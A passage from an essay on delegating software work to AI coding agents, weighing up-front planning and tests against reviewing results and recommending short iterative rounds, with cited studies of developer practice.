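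In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers and analysed 102 Reddit discussions. Many developers in those discussions put most of their effort into the plan so that they could leave agents alone for longer. One said that with a tight enough architecture and testing plan, the whole job could run in one pass. These developers chose to write about their methods, and failed plans are less appealing to post about, so the discussions may overrepresent plans that worked.

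Work at the start also needs checking. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) had an AI reviewer examine each planning document before the agent moved to the next stage. They told the reviewer to expect no defects most of the time. In the four projects with surviving reports, its first review found defects serious enough to block the work in 15 of 20 documents. The reviewer may have been too strict, and because Abdo and Brom ran no projects without it, they can't say whether fixing those defects saved work later.

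In a case by Abenhaim, an agent refined a specification through 14 rounds, comparing it with the existing code each time, before changing the code. It then took another 17 rounds to check the new code against the specification. The two stages together fixed 201 defects before a person ran the program. This is a good argument for careful preparation, but the preparation didn't remove the need to check the result.

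### The case for looking at results

Among the developers Park and colleagues observed, one revises the plan with an AI until satisfied before assigning the work. This developer says the plan "cannot capture all of my intent" and that the agent's guesses show up only in review.

A reader of Mollick's post made a related objection. Mollick counts each further attempt against delegation, but the reader finds that explaining an idea often leads to rethinking it, and evaluating a result always does. If so, a failed attempt has some value, and the formula underestimates what delegation is worth. Mollick's own students, for example, had four days to create a startup, and they could explore several ideas without committing to one because AI made it easy to change direction. Six hours spent on tests for the first idea would have been wasted if they had moved on to the next.

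Lessons from a review can also be reused. Park and colleagues found that some developers add their lessons to files that the agent reads before later tasks, and Osmani recommends turning each mistake into a test or a rule. The reviewer then gets the same benefit from repetition as someone who wrote the tests first, and knows that at least one agent has made the mistake. But the test or rule comes too late to prevent harm from the run that revealed the problem, such as a leak of customers' data.

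### Short rounds

Agents can produce a first result almost immediately. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), even the longer runs that developers described lasted only about 15 to 25 minutes. A requester can therefore write tests for what they are already sure of, let the agent work on a small part of the task, look at the result, and add tests for what they have learned.

This also limits the loss when the goal changes. In the invented example, the company could spend an hour and a half on tests before each of the first four runs. If the first result completely changed the company's mind, it would lose an hour and a half of work instead of six hours. The early runs would be less protected, so the company should first write tests for the most expensive errors.

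O'Reilly recommends small batches for another reason: a short change is easier to review, diagnose and undo than one of 4,000 lines. Fucci and colleagues' results fit this advice, but they come from people writing their own code. Someone who has to check an agent's work every 20 minutes can't leave it to run overnight, so short rounds are most useful early in a project, while the requester is still learning a lot from each result.

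The case for this compromise still rests mainly on practitioners' judgement. To test it, researchers could give requesters the same task, agent and number of hours, and randomly assign them to spend most of their time before the run, after it or in short rounds. The requesters would then use the results for a few weeks and record every error they had missed. They would have to need the task done, so that they could change their minds about what they wanted.
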